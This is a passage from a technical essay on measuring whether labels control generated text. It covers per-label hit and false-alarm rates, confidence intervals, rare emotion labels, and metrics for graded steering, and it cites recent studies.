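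The same classifier supplied both the reward and the score, so the reward's benefit is especially doubtful. The gain in top-1 accuracy is also only 0.7 points, less than two standard errors if the replies are treated as independent. The 2.2-point gain in top-5 accuracy is too large to be chance, but the reward was designed to move emojis into the classifier's top five. The human judgments don't show whether the reward helped, because nobody compared the two CVAE versions directly.

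The results don't include false-alarm rates, although the 1.94 million replies would have been enough to calculate them. If the classifier ranked the five most common emojis highest for every vague reply, a generator that ignored the label and always wrote "i'm not sure" would score 100% on those five and 0% on the rest. Without false-alarm rates, high scores for common emojis are therefore weak evidence that the label controls the text.

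The best-supported result is that the CVAE outperformed the plain model. The classifier played no part in training either model, and human judges also thought the CVAE's replies fitted the emojis better. The increase in variety doesn't depend on the classifier. The data don't establish how much the reward improved control, whether it helped rarer emojis in a way people would notice, or whether the 32 rarest emojis worked as labels.

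### Top-k credit and merged labels

Zhou and Wang used top-5 accuracy because some emojis have overlapping meanings. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalising a generator for choosing one smiling face over another, but it also makes success by chance more likely. In a full swap with K labels, a generator that ignores the label has an average top-k accuracy of k/K, which is 5/64 = 7.8% for the emojis.

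Reporting only some of the labels can raise this baseline. Every reply has five emojis in its top five, so the 64 scores of a generator that ignores the label always add up to 500%. If those five always came from the 32 plotted emojis, the plotted scores would average 500%/32 = 15.6%.

Top-k accuracy is also stricter for some labels than for others. Suppose eight of the emojis express laughter and a reply fits all of them equally well. Only five can be in the top five, so even a perfect generator would succeed 62.5% of the time on these labels. Success is easier for an emoji with no similar alternatives, because it can be in the top five even if the classifier ranks four unrelated emojis above it.

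Merging near-synonyms into groups avoids this problem. Suppose requests for anger produce 50% anger and 40% annoyance, and requests for annoyance produce 45% of each. The separate hit rates are 50% and 45%, but both rise to 90% if the two labels form one group. Reporting both sets of results would show that the generator expresses the general emotion well but barely distinguishes anger from annoyance.

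The experimenter should choose the groups before seeing the generator's output, based on which labels people confuse in human text. Otherwise, the experimenter could easily hide a failure by merging labels. In the opening example, merging fear with sadness would raise the success rate for fear from 0% to 90%.

Merging also changes the chance score. If 16 of the 64 emojis belong to one group, a generator that ignores the label and always writes text from that group will succeed on 25% of requests. Averaging the scores within each group and then across the G groups returns the chance score to 1/G.

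### A reporting template

A good report gives each label its own row, with the number of outputs, the hit rate, a confidence interval and the false-alarm rate. The next table does this for the generator from the opening example. The generator has the same tendencies as before, but this time the experimenter has requested each emotion for the same 100 inputs.

| Label | Outputs | Hit rate (%) | 95% interval, corrected for three labels | False-alarm rate (%) | Difference |
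|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 100 | 95 | 86.9–98.2 | 15.0 | 80.0 |
| Sadness | 100 | 80 | 68.9–87.8 | 47.5 | 32.5 |
| Fear | 100 | 0 | 0.0–5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The false-alarm rate for sadness is high because most requests for fear produce sad replies.

The intervals come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a label succeeds in a share p of n outputs, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

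where z is 1.96 for a single 95% interval. The better-known formula p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) fails for labels that never work, because it gives an interval of zero width at p = 0. With Wilson's formula, zero successes in 10 outputs give an interval from 0% to 27.8%. Ten requests for fear are therefore too few to rule out a success rate of one in four.

The formula assumes that replies are independent. If the generator writes several replies to each input under the same label, the experimenter should bootstrap over inputs instead. The experimenter should also bootstrap over inputs for the false-alarm rate, because it combines replies to one input under several labels. Neither method accounts for the evaluator's mistakes, so the table should also include the evaluator's accuracy for each label on human-labelled text.

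Testing many labels makes chance findings likely. If none of 64 labels had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would produce about three apparent successes on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of labels. For confidence intervals, this raises z from 1.96 to 2.39 for three labels and to 3.36 for 64. With 64 labels, keeping the intervals as narrow as before takes almost three times as many outputs.

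Holm's method is less strict when the aim is only to decide which labels work:

1. Calculate a p-value for each label, for example with a permutation test of the difference between its hit rate and false-alarm rate.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is above its limit. The labels before it have passed.

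The permutation test needs enough shuffles for a p-value to reach the first limit, which is 0.00078 for 64 labels. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000 = 0.001, so no label could pass, however well it worked. The test needs at least 1,279 shuffles, and 9,999 would be safer.

### Pooled and per-label scores since 2025

Some recent papers still summarise control in one number. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* ranks prompting techniques by a single Emotion Score, and the best technique scored 0.785. *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pools even more labels, with a system that controls 17 attributes, including six emotions, five styles and four topics. The system combines the word probabilities of models fine-tuned for different attributes, then rewrites the text until a set of classifiers scores it close to the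 requested strengths.

C3TG's pooled accuracy was 90.39% on five-sentence stories and 85.56% on longer ones, compared with 89.45% and 80.02% for a plain prompt. If the test requested all 17 attributes equally often, the 0.94-point lead on short stories could come from a 16-point improvement in one attribute and no change in the others. Accuracy could also have fallen on several attributes despite the overall lead.

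The classifiers that guided C3TG's rewriting also appear to have scored the results, which would favour C3TG over the prompt. Human raters scored the two almost equally for showing the requested attributes in short stories, giving C3TG 4.74 out of 5 and the prompt 4.73. The gap was larger on longer stories, at 3.65 against 3.24.

Averaging causes a similar problem in a test of conflicting emotions. Li and colleagues asked for a story with a fear score of 0.7, a joy score of 1.0 and fixed levels of four other attributes. The average deviation from the targets was 0.08. If that average covers all six attributes, fear, one of the two emotions being tested, could have missed its target by 0.48 while the other five attributes matched theirs exactly.

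Wang and colleagues report a success rate for each emotion, although their abstract gives only the average, 99.65%. They reached that average by amplifying emotion-related neurons and attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B. The same method averaged only 66.18% on Qwen2.5-7B.

The tests were large enough to compare emotions reliably. Steering Llama toward surprise succeeded in 67.7% of 480 replies, which gives a 95% interval of 63.4% to 71.7%, far below the rates for the other five emotions. But the judge checked each reply only against its target emotion, so the published figures don't show how often replies with other target emotions also sounded surprised.

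A smaller test leaves much more uncertainty. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 50 prompts to test steering toward six emotions. With one output per prompt, a 50% success rate for an emotion would have an interval of about 37% to 63%. An output succeeds only if a classifier scores the requested emotion above 0.5, so it can fail even when that emotion scores highest. The success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from an evaluator that always picks the most likely emotion.

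Even averages in the same paper can differ depending on how much weight they give common labels. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Qwen3-4B matched the user's emotion in 58.6% of its replies overall, but the mean of the seven per-emotion rates was 44.2%. The model matched 82.7% of neutral messages and 80.8% of joyful ones but only 14.4% of disgusted ones. The same gap can arise when testing whether a label controls generated text.

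That study also gives the precision for each emotion, which is the share of replies showing that emotion that were responses to messages with the same emotion. After an instruction to be very emotional, Qwen matched 94.9% of sad messages, but only 14.6% of its sad replies were to sad messages. Low precision can show that a model overuses a label. But unlike the false-alarm rate, precision depends on how common the label is in the test, so it can't be compared between tests with different proportions of that label.

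### Which emotion appears instead

The most informative recent evaluations measure every emotion in every output. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* plots the proportion of sentences in each of seven categories for each target emotion. This plot shows the same information as the table of requested against detected emotions.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, 190 people rated texts for all six emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. A Llama-3 model had written the texts at eight steering strengths, from none to just below the level where the text often became incoherent. The table shows the mean rating of the target emotion. "Agreement" is the reliability of the average of ten raters, where 1 is perfect, and the last column is the correlation between the human ratings and a classifier's scores across the eight strengths.

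| Target | No steering | Strongest steering | Agreement | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.87 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.81 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.85 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.71 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.79 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.157 |

The average increase is 2.2 points, but surprise didn't increase at all. Raters' agreement on surprise was also low, which could be because none of the texts was much more surprising than the others. This kind of reliability compares differences between texts with differences between raters, so it can be low even if people can recognise surprise.

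The way the study merged labels may have contributed to the failure. The study built its steering vectors from GoEmotions comments, after using the data set's official mapping to reduce the 27 original emotions to six. That mapping groups curiosity, confusion and realization with surprise. Steering toward the average of all four emotions could well produce text that readers don't find surprising.

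The ratings of the other emotions also show why the choice of evaluator matters. Steering toward anger raised the classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just above 0.5. People noticed more anger, along with more disgust and sadness. Scoring each label with the classifier alone would have counted most of the angry texts as failures. The correlation of 0.758 for anger doesn't show this problem, because two sets of scores can rise together even if one stays far too low.

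### Baselines and ceilings for each label

A hit rate is easier to interpret next to the rate without control. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports both for nine emotions, although its steering affects how a model classifies the emotion of a text rather than what the model writes. On English texts, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of choosing "anger" from 21% to 58%, and its rate of choosing "envy" from 0% to 92%. The rates after steering differ by 34 points, but the increases differ by 55.

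Steering can also start to work at different points in training for different labels. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, using ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the outputs. Steering toward anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, then quickly became effective. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and remained weaker. Averaging the six emotions would have made these changes look like one gradual improvement.

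A label's ceiling is the score it could be expected to reach with the evaluator in use. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tests emotional steering in a model that produces speech, and uses the score of real human speech expressing each emotion as that emotion's ceiling. Anger reached about a quarter of its ceiling and surprise less than a third. In both cases, the output sounded more happy than anything else. Adding random vectors of the same size left the mix of emotions almost unchanged, so the shift toward happiness came from the emotion vectors and not from disturbing the model.

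Dividing by the human score makes labels fairer to compare when the evaluator recognises some emotions better than others. However, a model can exceed the human score. The reinforced CVAE's top-1 accuracy was 42.1/32.1 = 131% of the human score, because its replies were more stereotyped than the human replies it imitated.

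## Testing labels that are rare in the training data

A low score for a rare label may mean that the generator can't express the label or that the evaluator can't recognise it. Which is more likely depends on where examples are scarce. There may have been too few to train the generator, train the evaluator or check the evaluator's accuracy. There may also be few human-written texts with the label to compare the outputs with.

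These shortages can occur separately. MReD, the meta-review dataset that Chai and colleagues used, has nine sentence categories. The smallest is "AC disagreement", in which the area chair, who writes the meta-review, disagrees with the reviewers. The generator had 24 training sentences from this category. The classifier that scored its output was trained on a larger set of 37,252 sentences, which probably included more of them. An instruction-following model may need no examples to write a grieving reply, but the experimenter often has hardly any genuine ones for checking the evaluator.

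An experimenter can generate as many outputs as they like for any label. Chai and colleagues requested every category for their test inputs, which would give about 1,500 attempts at the smallest category. But extra outputs don't make up for a shortage of human-written texts with that label.

Suppose an evaluator recognises 30% of the texts that show relief (tpr = 0.30) and wrongly detects relief in 1% of the others (fpr = 0.01). A generator that truly succeeds 80% of the time will get a score of

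0.30 · 0.80 + 0.01 · 0.20 = 24.2%.

The correction formula for classify and count would turn this 24.2% back into 80% if the experimenter knew the true positive rate (tpr) exactly. Suppose instead that the experimenter estimated the tpr from 20 human-written texts about relief, of which the evaluator recognised 6. The 95% interval for the tpr then runs from 0.146 to 0.519. At the upper end, the generator's true success rate would be (0.242 − 0.01)/(0.519 − 0.01), or about 46%. At the lower end, the formula gives more than 100%, so the data are consistent with any success rate from about 46% to 100%.

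Generating a million more outputs would not change this range. Even if the evaluator were tested on ten times as many human texts and recognised 60 out of 200, the lower end would rise only to 65%. When the evaluator is this weak, it is far better to have people read the outputs than to have them help measure the evaluator's mistakes. If they read 100 outputs and found relief in 80, the interval would be 71% to 87%.

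### What 18 test sentences can establish

MReD's test set has 18 sentences from the "AC disagreement" category. If the classifier recognised 15 of them, its true positive rate could be between 61% and 94%. If it also had a false positive rate of 1% and detected disagreement in half of the outputs that should show it, the generator's true success rate would be between 53% and 82%. Even if the classifier recognised all 18 sentences, that would only show that its true positive rate is above about 82%.

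It is also hard to compare two generators on the 18 matched inputs. If one succeeds on 9 inputs and the other succeeds on the same 9 and 5 more, the second's success rate is 28 percentage points higher, but a sign test gives a p-value of 2 · (1/2)⁵ = 0.06.

The published averages don't show whether rare labels control the text either. Chai and colleagues' best method reached 87.1% control accuracy over all nine categories. If each category counts equally, a generator could get that score by succeeding 98% of the time on eight categories and never expressing disagreement. Likewise, the classifier could reach its macro-F1 of 79% with an F1 of zero on the smallest category and an average of 89% on the rest.

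### How well evaluators recognise rare emotions

Examples of some emotions are hard to collect. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) tried to balance the emotions when they selected comments for the GoEmotions dataset, but admiration was still 30 times as frequent as grief. Among the 36,308 training comments with a single label, Iyer and colleagues counted 88 for relief and 39 for grief. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 93,000 comments to find 100 that express grief.

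The next table compares two classifiers trained on this data. The first is Demszky and colleagues' own, from 2020. The second is SamLowe's *roberta-base-go_emotions*, which has had more than 800,000 downloads in a month. It gives each label a probability and normally counts a label as detected if its probability is above 0.5. The last column shows the share of comments it finds when each label instead has its own threshold, chosen to maximize F1.

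| Label | Test comments | F1, 2020 classifier | Found at 0.5 (%) | Found with own threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 352 | 0.86 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Realization | 145 | 0.21 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Remorse | 56 | 0.66 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
| Nervousness | 23 | 0.35 | 13.0 | 34.8 |
| Pride | 16 | 0.36 | 0.0 | 43.8 |
| Relief | 11 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Grief | 6 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

At the usual threshold, SamLowe's classifier detects none of the comments about pride, relief or grief. An experimenter who used it this way might well give a generator zero for grief even if it always succeeded. The classifier's accuracy on grief is still 99.9%, because "no grief" is the right answer for almost every comment.

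Lowering the threshold for relief to 0.05 helps a good deal. The classifier then finds 7 of the 11 relief comments and wrongly detects relief in about 39 of the other 5,400. Only 15% of its detections are correct, mostly because relief is so rare in the test set. The false positive rate is 0.7%, which would do little harm in a label-swap test unless the generator's outputs for other labels resemble relief more than ordinary comments do. The main problem is that 7 out of 11 is compatible with a true positive rate anywhere from 35% to 85%. Choosing the threshold on the same 11 comments would also make the result look better than it is.

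A good average can hide these gaps. Inoshita and colleagues compared the distribution of labels chosen by people with the distributions from several models, and SamLowe's classifier came much closer to people than any of the four language models. But only 23 of the 2,000 comments in their sample were labeled with grief, and they advise caution about grief, relief and pride.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores. Demszky and colleagues describe their three worst labels, grief, relief and realization, as the least frequent. But realization scored far lower than remorse despite having more than twice as many test comments. Remorse has a telltale word, "sorry". Grief has weaker word cues, with only "died" and "rip" standing out clearly. People also agreed least about grief and nervousness. More training examples might therefore help less than we would expect from the counts alone.

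Early classifiers had similar trouble with emojis. In the SemEval-2018 contest, where systems had to predict which of 20 common emojis belonged to a tweet, the best English system had a macro-F1 of about 0.36.

Small test sets are still a problem in recent work. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction by language models, tested how well a classifier assigns the GoEmotions labels to literary prose. The classifier found none of the 4 texts about grief, only 2 of the 14 about relief, and both texts about gratitude. But the confidence intervals for grief (0% to 49%) and gratitude (34% to 100%) overlap, so the test can't show which of the two the classifier recognises better. The study's main analyses use broader families of emotions instead.

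Adding artificial training examples can help a classifier predict labels it would otherwise never predict. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), the original classifier never predicted anger, fear or surprise. The smallest amount of added data raised their F1 scores from zero to 0.305, 0.320 and 0.207, and larger amounts brought less consistent gains. If the classifier will be used to evaluate a generator, the added examples shouldn't come from that generator, because the classifier may learn patterns specific to its text and count them as evidence of the label.

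Language-model judges can make the opposite mistake and assign a label too often. Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, had GPT-5.2 write scenes in which the same event pleases one person and upsets another, without naming either emotion. Two annotators labelled 1,000 of them. GPT-5.5 then chose among five positive emotions for one person and five negative ones for the other. It identified 95.9% of the cases of relief, but only 42.2% of its relief choices were correct.

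These figures imply that it chose relief for about 290 of the 779 people who felt some other positive emotion, a false positive rate of 37%. A generator that wrote similar scenes of joy, pride or gratitude whenever it was asked for relief would therefore score about 37% without ever producing a scene of relief. The usual check, whether the judge recognises genuine examples of relief, would not reveal this.

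### What failure on a rare label looks like

A generator that hasn't learned a label may express a more common neighbour instead, such as sadness in place of grief. The 2020 GoEmotions classifier mistook grief for sadness, pride for admiration and nervousness for fear. Iyer and colleagues found related overlaps inside seven language models. When they grouped the models' activations, fear and nervousness were among the three most entangled of 378 pairs of labels in every model, and grief and sadness were among the top eleven. They didn't test what the models write, but a generator built on such a model could easily treat two entangled labels as one.

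The requested-by-detected table shows drift only if the evaluator can tell similar labels apart. If it labels half of all genuine grief texts as sadness, it will also mislabel half the output of a generator that expresses grief perfectly. Human readers can check whether the generator distinguishes the two labels without any genuine examples. They see two replies to the same message, one generated for "grief" and one for "sadness", and pick the one that expresses grief. With 100 independent pairs, at least 61 answers must be correct to rule out guessing at the 5% level.

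Another possibility is a handful of repeated templates. Suppose an experimenter requests relief for 100 different messages. Half of the replies open with the same four words, 30 share another opening, and the remaining 20 all differ. The probability that two replies drawn at random (with replacement) have the same opening is

0.5² + 0.3² + 20 · 0.01² = 0.342.

The inverse, 1/0.342 = 2.9, is the effective number of openings. It would be 100 if every opening were different. Comparing this number with the one for a common label on the same 100 messages shows whether openings under the rare label are unusually repetitive.

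A generator trained on few examples may also copy them. For each output, a short program can find the longest run of words that also occurs in the training texts for that label. Some overlap is normal, so the experimenter needs a baseline, such as the overlap between those training texts and unseen human texts with the same label. If there are only 24 training sentences, a person can read them next to the outputs. People outside the company usually cannot search a large pretrained model's original training data, but the fine-tuning data and any examples in the prompt are still worth checking.

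Finally, the output may be generic. Asking readers to guess the label reveals replies that fit several emotions, but a reply can also be vague about content. For example, "I can't believe this happened" could answer almost any message. To test for this, the experimenter can show readers a reply with four messages and ask which one it answers. If readers do little better than chance (25%) on the rare label but much better on common ones, the replies generated for the rare label barely depend on the input message. This test also detects repeated templates.

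### Collapse within a class in image generation

The clearest evidence that rare labels can produce repetitive output comes from images. *Improving GANs for Long-Tailed Data through Group Spectral Regularization* (Rangwani, Jaswani and colleagues, 2022) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The hardest test had 5,000 training images for the most common class and 5 for the rarest. The generator could end up repeating a single pattern for rare classes, while its images of common classes stayed varied.

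The collapse coincided with a sudden, abnormal rise in the spectral norm of the parameters that the generator uses only for that class. The spectral norm is the most that these parameters, arranged as a matrix, can stretch a vector. In earlier work, the discriminator's spectral norm could be used to predict collapse, but here it looked normal. A check on the whole system can therefore miss a failure that affects only one label.

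Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, have a related problem. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) observed in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* that generated images of a rare class clustered around the few training images. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. A standard model trained on an imbalanced version of one collection scored 21.3 on the most common third of classes and 40.1 on the rarest third. The same kind of model scored 25.6 on those same rarest-third classes when trained on the original, balanced collection, so their subjects were not the main difficulty.

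Chen and colleagues also explain why a label can work perfectly while the output collapses. The information that a model's internal representation h carries about an image x and its class c has two parts:

I(h; x, c) = I(h; c) + I(h; x | c)

The first part can reach its maximum even if every image of a class has the same representation, whereas the second requires differences within the class. Similarly, a text generator with one fixed reply for each of K labels would have 100% control success and the maximum responsiveness, log₂ K bits. But I(X; Y | C), the information that the reply carries about the message once the label is known, would be zero. Asking readers to match replies to messages roughly tests this quantity.

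Scores that combine image quality and variety can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues' method improved the FID of rare classes from 33.9 to 22.5 on a large collection of photographs, but their measure of overall diversity fell slightly, from 18.6% to 17.3%. The improvement in FID may come more from better-looking images than from greater variety.

Fixing collapse can bring back drift. In his thesis, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) reports that the 2022 method led to confusion between classes on large datasets. He developed another method to keep images both varied and true to their class. An experimenter who fixes repetitive output for a rare label should therefore check again whether the label still works.

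Text generators probably won't fail in exactly the same ways. A GAN's generator is trained only to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real, so it can do well for a while with very few patterns. A language model is trained to predict its training texts and incurs a large loss whenever it gives one of them a low probability, so training works against leaving any out. When there are few examples, copying is therefore more of a concern than collapse. The image models were also trained from scratch, whereas most current text generators have already been trained on a vast amount of writing.

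How the label enters the model also matters. MojiTalk's separate embedding for each emoji resembles the class-specific parameters in a GAN, because it is trained mainly on replies with that emoji. A label written in plain words uses parameters that are also trained on the rest of the training text. The image results are a good reason to check for collapse in text, but they don't show how often it happens there.

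### Training on generated text and testing on real text

One test can detect several of these failures at once:

1. Generate the same number of texts under each label.
2. Train a classifier to predict the requested label from the generated text.
3. Measure, for each label, how many human-written texts it classifies correctly.
4. If there are enough human texts, train a second classifier on an equal number of them and compare the results.

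If requests for grief produce ordinary sadness, a classifier trained on that text will learn to detect sadness and fail on real grief. If they produce a few templates, it will learn to recognise those and miss other expressions of grief. If they produce generic text, it will learn very little.

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari used this idea for image generation in *How Good Is My GAN?* (2018) and called it GAN-train. Ravuri and Vinyals applied it to ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019) and found particular classes that the generators had failed to capture.

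Later work turned the test into a way to improve classifiers. In *DiffuLT*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on unbalanced data, used it to add images to the rare classes, and trained a classifier on the real and generated images together. Generators with better FID scores led to more accurate classifiers. But the classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence about the generator when the training set includes real images, because the classifier can learn from those even if the generated ones are poor.

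Shao and colleagues also filtered the generated images, and two of their three filters kept those closest to a real training image. This is a reasonable way to remove bad images, but it favours copies. Training a classifier on generated text doesn't detect copying either, because copies of the generator's 24 training sentences would be about as useful to the classifier as the originals. The test therefore needs a separate check for copying.

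The test can also be too strict. A reply such as "Thank goodness, that could have been so much worse" successfully expresses relief, but a classifier trained on thousands of such obvious replies might miss the subtler relief in real comments. A poor result therefore shows that the generated text differs from human writing, but the label may still have controlled it.

Bommana and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They trained one classifier on their model-written scenes and another on an equal number of GoEmotions examples, then tested both on ten other collections. The classifier trained on scenes did better on two dialogue collections, and the one trained on GoEmotions did slightly better on GoEmotions itself and one other collection. But the training labels came from human annotators, so the results show how useful the texts are, not whether GPT-5.2 expressed the emotions it was asked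 for.

Step 3 is the weak point for rare labels because few test comments have them. GoEmotions has only 11 test comments for relief, so each one changes the result by 9 percentage points. If the classifier found 7 of them and another classifier trained on a different generator's text found 4, the difference could easily be due to chance. Generating more text improves the training in step 2 but doesn't increase the number of test comments.

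### A procedure for a limited budget

A random sample of natural text contains few examples of rare labels, so having people label one is a poor use of a small budget. Of 1,000 single-label GoEmotions comments, about one would express grief. If people label generated text instead, the experimenter can choose how many outputs to show them for each requested label.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 readings for 28 labels. An even split gives each label about 36, enough for an interval up to 31 points wide. If the evaluator already has a good record on 20 common labels, it makes more sense to spend 100 readings on each of the 8 rare ones and use the remaining 200 to spot-check the rest. The intervals for the rare labels will then be at most 19 points wide. The following steps put the rare labels first:

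1. Write a short definition of each rare label that separates it from its neighbours, and decide how wide an interval is too wide to be useful.
2. Generate outputs for the same inputs under every label.
3. Have readers label 20 outputs for each rare label without seeing the request. Their options should include the neighbouring labels.
4. Stop if none of the 20 succeed, since the success rate is then probably below 16%. Stop too if all of them do, since it is then probably above 84%. Otherwise, continue to 100.
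5. Run the evaluator on the same outputs and on every genuine example available. If it finds relief in 24% of the outputs and 30% of the genuine texts, and its false positive rate is near zero, the outputs are doing about 80% as well as they could.
6. Check the outputs for repeated templates and copying.

Two readers per output would double the cost, so a fixed budget may mean testing fewer labels. Dropping a label is better than testing it with only five readings.

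If the number of readings is still small, related labels can lend each other strength. Unlike merging, partial pooling keeps the labels separate. It moves each estimate toward the group's average, and moves it further when the label has less data. For a label with s successes in n outputs, a simple version is

(s + κ · μ) / (n + κ).

Here μ is the average success rate of the related labels, and κ is the number of readings this average counts as. If the true success rates in the group have a standard deviation of τ, then κ = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1. With an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, κ is 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20. The estimate for a common label with 80 successes in 100 outputs would fall only from 80% to 78%, while the estimate for a rare label with 3 successes in 6 would rise from 50% to 65%.

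Partial pooling assumes there is no reason in advance to expect the rare label to work differently from the others, but the test is meant to find out whether it does. If all six outputs for grief failed, the formula would still give 14/26 = 54%, although a label that truly worked 70% of the time would fail six times in a row in less than one in a thousand tests. Reports should therefore always show the raw counts next to the pooled estimate. It is also safer to pool rare labels with other rare labels, or to let the expected success rate depend on how many training examples a label has. The same method and warning apply to the evaluator's true positive rate.

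Sometimes the honest result is "not measurable". This is different from 0%, as in this invented report:

| Label | Readers found it | Evaluator found it | In genuine texts, evaluator found it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 80 of 100 | 24% | 6 of 20 | Works, 71–87% |
| Pride | 0 of 20 | 2% | 9 of 16 | Fails, 0–16% |
| Grief | No agreement | 0% | 0 of 6 | Not measurable |

Using the evaluator alone, the experimenter would have counted all three labels as failures. Generating more text would not help test the grief label, because neither the evaluator nor the readers can reliably identify texts that show grief. A clearer definition might help the readers agree. If it doesn't, the experimenter can only report on sadness and grief together.

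### Whether large pretrained models remove the problem

Large models have made it easier to generate text for labels that are rare in a particular collection. Annotators chose relief for 221 people in Bommana and colleagues' scenes and pride for 166, although both are among the rarest labels in GoEmotions. GPT-5.2 can therefore write scenes that readers associate with these emotions. But the balanced totals don't show how often it followed a particular request, since a scene meant to show pride might have come across as relief. Readers also had only five positive emotions to choose from, and Bommana and colleagues had left out close pairs such as grief and sadness in advance.

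Large models also help as evaluators. Piccolo and colleagues tested systems on a collection with only 1,388 training texts. The classifier trained on those texts made more errors on every emotion than the systems that needed no training, especially on fear. The researchers suggest that trained systems learn the conventions of a collection, while untrained ones apply a general idea of each emotion, which helps when data is scarce.

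A test's labeling conventions can affect scores a great deal. On GoEmotions, the leading untrained systems scored 0.81 to 0.83 on joy, and the trained classifiers scored 0.93. "Joy" in that test covers many different positive emotions, which a system can't infer from the word alone.

Smaller models still have trouble with fine distinctions between labels. Iyer and colleagues gave seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters the full list of 28 GoEmotions labels, and the best macro-F1 was 0.289. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations scored 0.360 to 0.404, but they needed labelled examples for training, which are scarce for grief. These results can't be used to predict how well the strongest current models would do, because those models are much larger.

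GPT-5.5 applied the label "relief" too often. Its overall macro-F1 in the same test was 67.3%, while the annotators' first answers scored 93.0% against the final labels. A model can define relief correctly and still overuse the label, and only texts with trustworthy human labels can reveal this. A more capable judge therefore needs this check as much as a weak one does. Using a more capable judge also doesn't make human texts for comparison easier to find.

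Some labels have no everyday meaning. "AC disagreement" is obscure outside academic reviewing, and a company's own codes may mean nothing outside the company. The prompt then has to define the label, perhaps with examples. Genuine examples used in the prompt can't also be used to test the evaluator, so with 20 examples it may be best to put two or three in the prompt and keep the rest for the test.

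## Measuring how far the output moves and what else changes

A yes-or-no judgment works for a label like "angry", which names an attribute without an amount, but many requests specify an amount. If a user asks for a slightly more formal email and the model writes something like a contract, a classifier that only checks for formality will record a success. It will also miss changes the user didn't ask for, such as doubling the email's length.

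### Requesting several levels

To test graded control, an experimenter can request the same attribute at several levels and measure how much of it each output shows. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B with settings such as "formality: 2/7" and had GPT-5-mini rate the results from 1 to 7. They fitted a line to the ratings, where a slope of 1 would mean that each extra step requested raised the rating by one point. The average slope was 0.32, so raising the request from 1 to 7 raised the rating by only about two points.

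Their own method brought the slope to 0.61. It calculates how much a phrase such as "in a formal tone" changes the log-probability of each possible next token, then multiplies that change by the value of a slider. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, and a judge that rarely gives scores near the ends of its scale would flatten both slopes. The difference between the slopes is therefore more reliable than either slope on its own.

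Another approach checks only whether the outputs fall in the requested order. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) asked models for five levels of attributes such as humour and clarity, and used GPT-4.1 to compare the outputs two at a time. When Gemma 3-12B wrote stories, the requested order of clarity correlated with the judged order at 0.92. When the prompt also set a level of politeness, the correlation fell to 0.35. Qwen3-14B's correlation fell less, from 0.89 to 0.74. Testing attributes one at a time can therefore overstate how well a model controls them when users combine them.

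A rank correlation ignores distance, so five outputs that barely differ will still score 1 if they are in the right order. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes measuring both the rank correlation and how far the output has moved toward the target at each strength. He also tests whether reversing an intervention moves the output back.

### Source, request and output as points

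Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure the amount of change and its side effects together. They describe each text by several attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that every text is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Let s be the source text, g the point the user requests and o the output. The requested change is r = g − s and the actual change is d = o − s. With ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, the three measures are:

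steering error = ‖g − o‖

miscalibration = |1 − (r · d)/‖r‖²|

orthogonality = ‖d − [(r · d)/‖r‖²] · r‖ / ‖d‖

Steering error is the distance between the output and the target. Miscalibration is how far the output undershoots or overshoots in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that is perpendicular to the requested change, which equals the sine of the angle between the two.

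Suppose a source text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The table shows four possible outputs.

| Output | Difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too easy, much more formal | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Right difficulty, much more formal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
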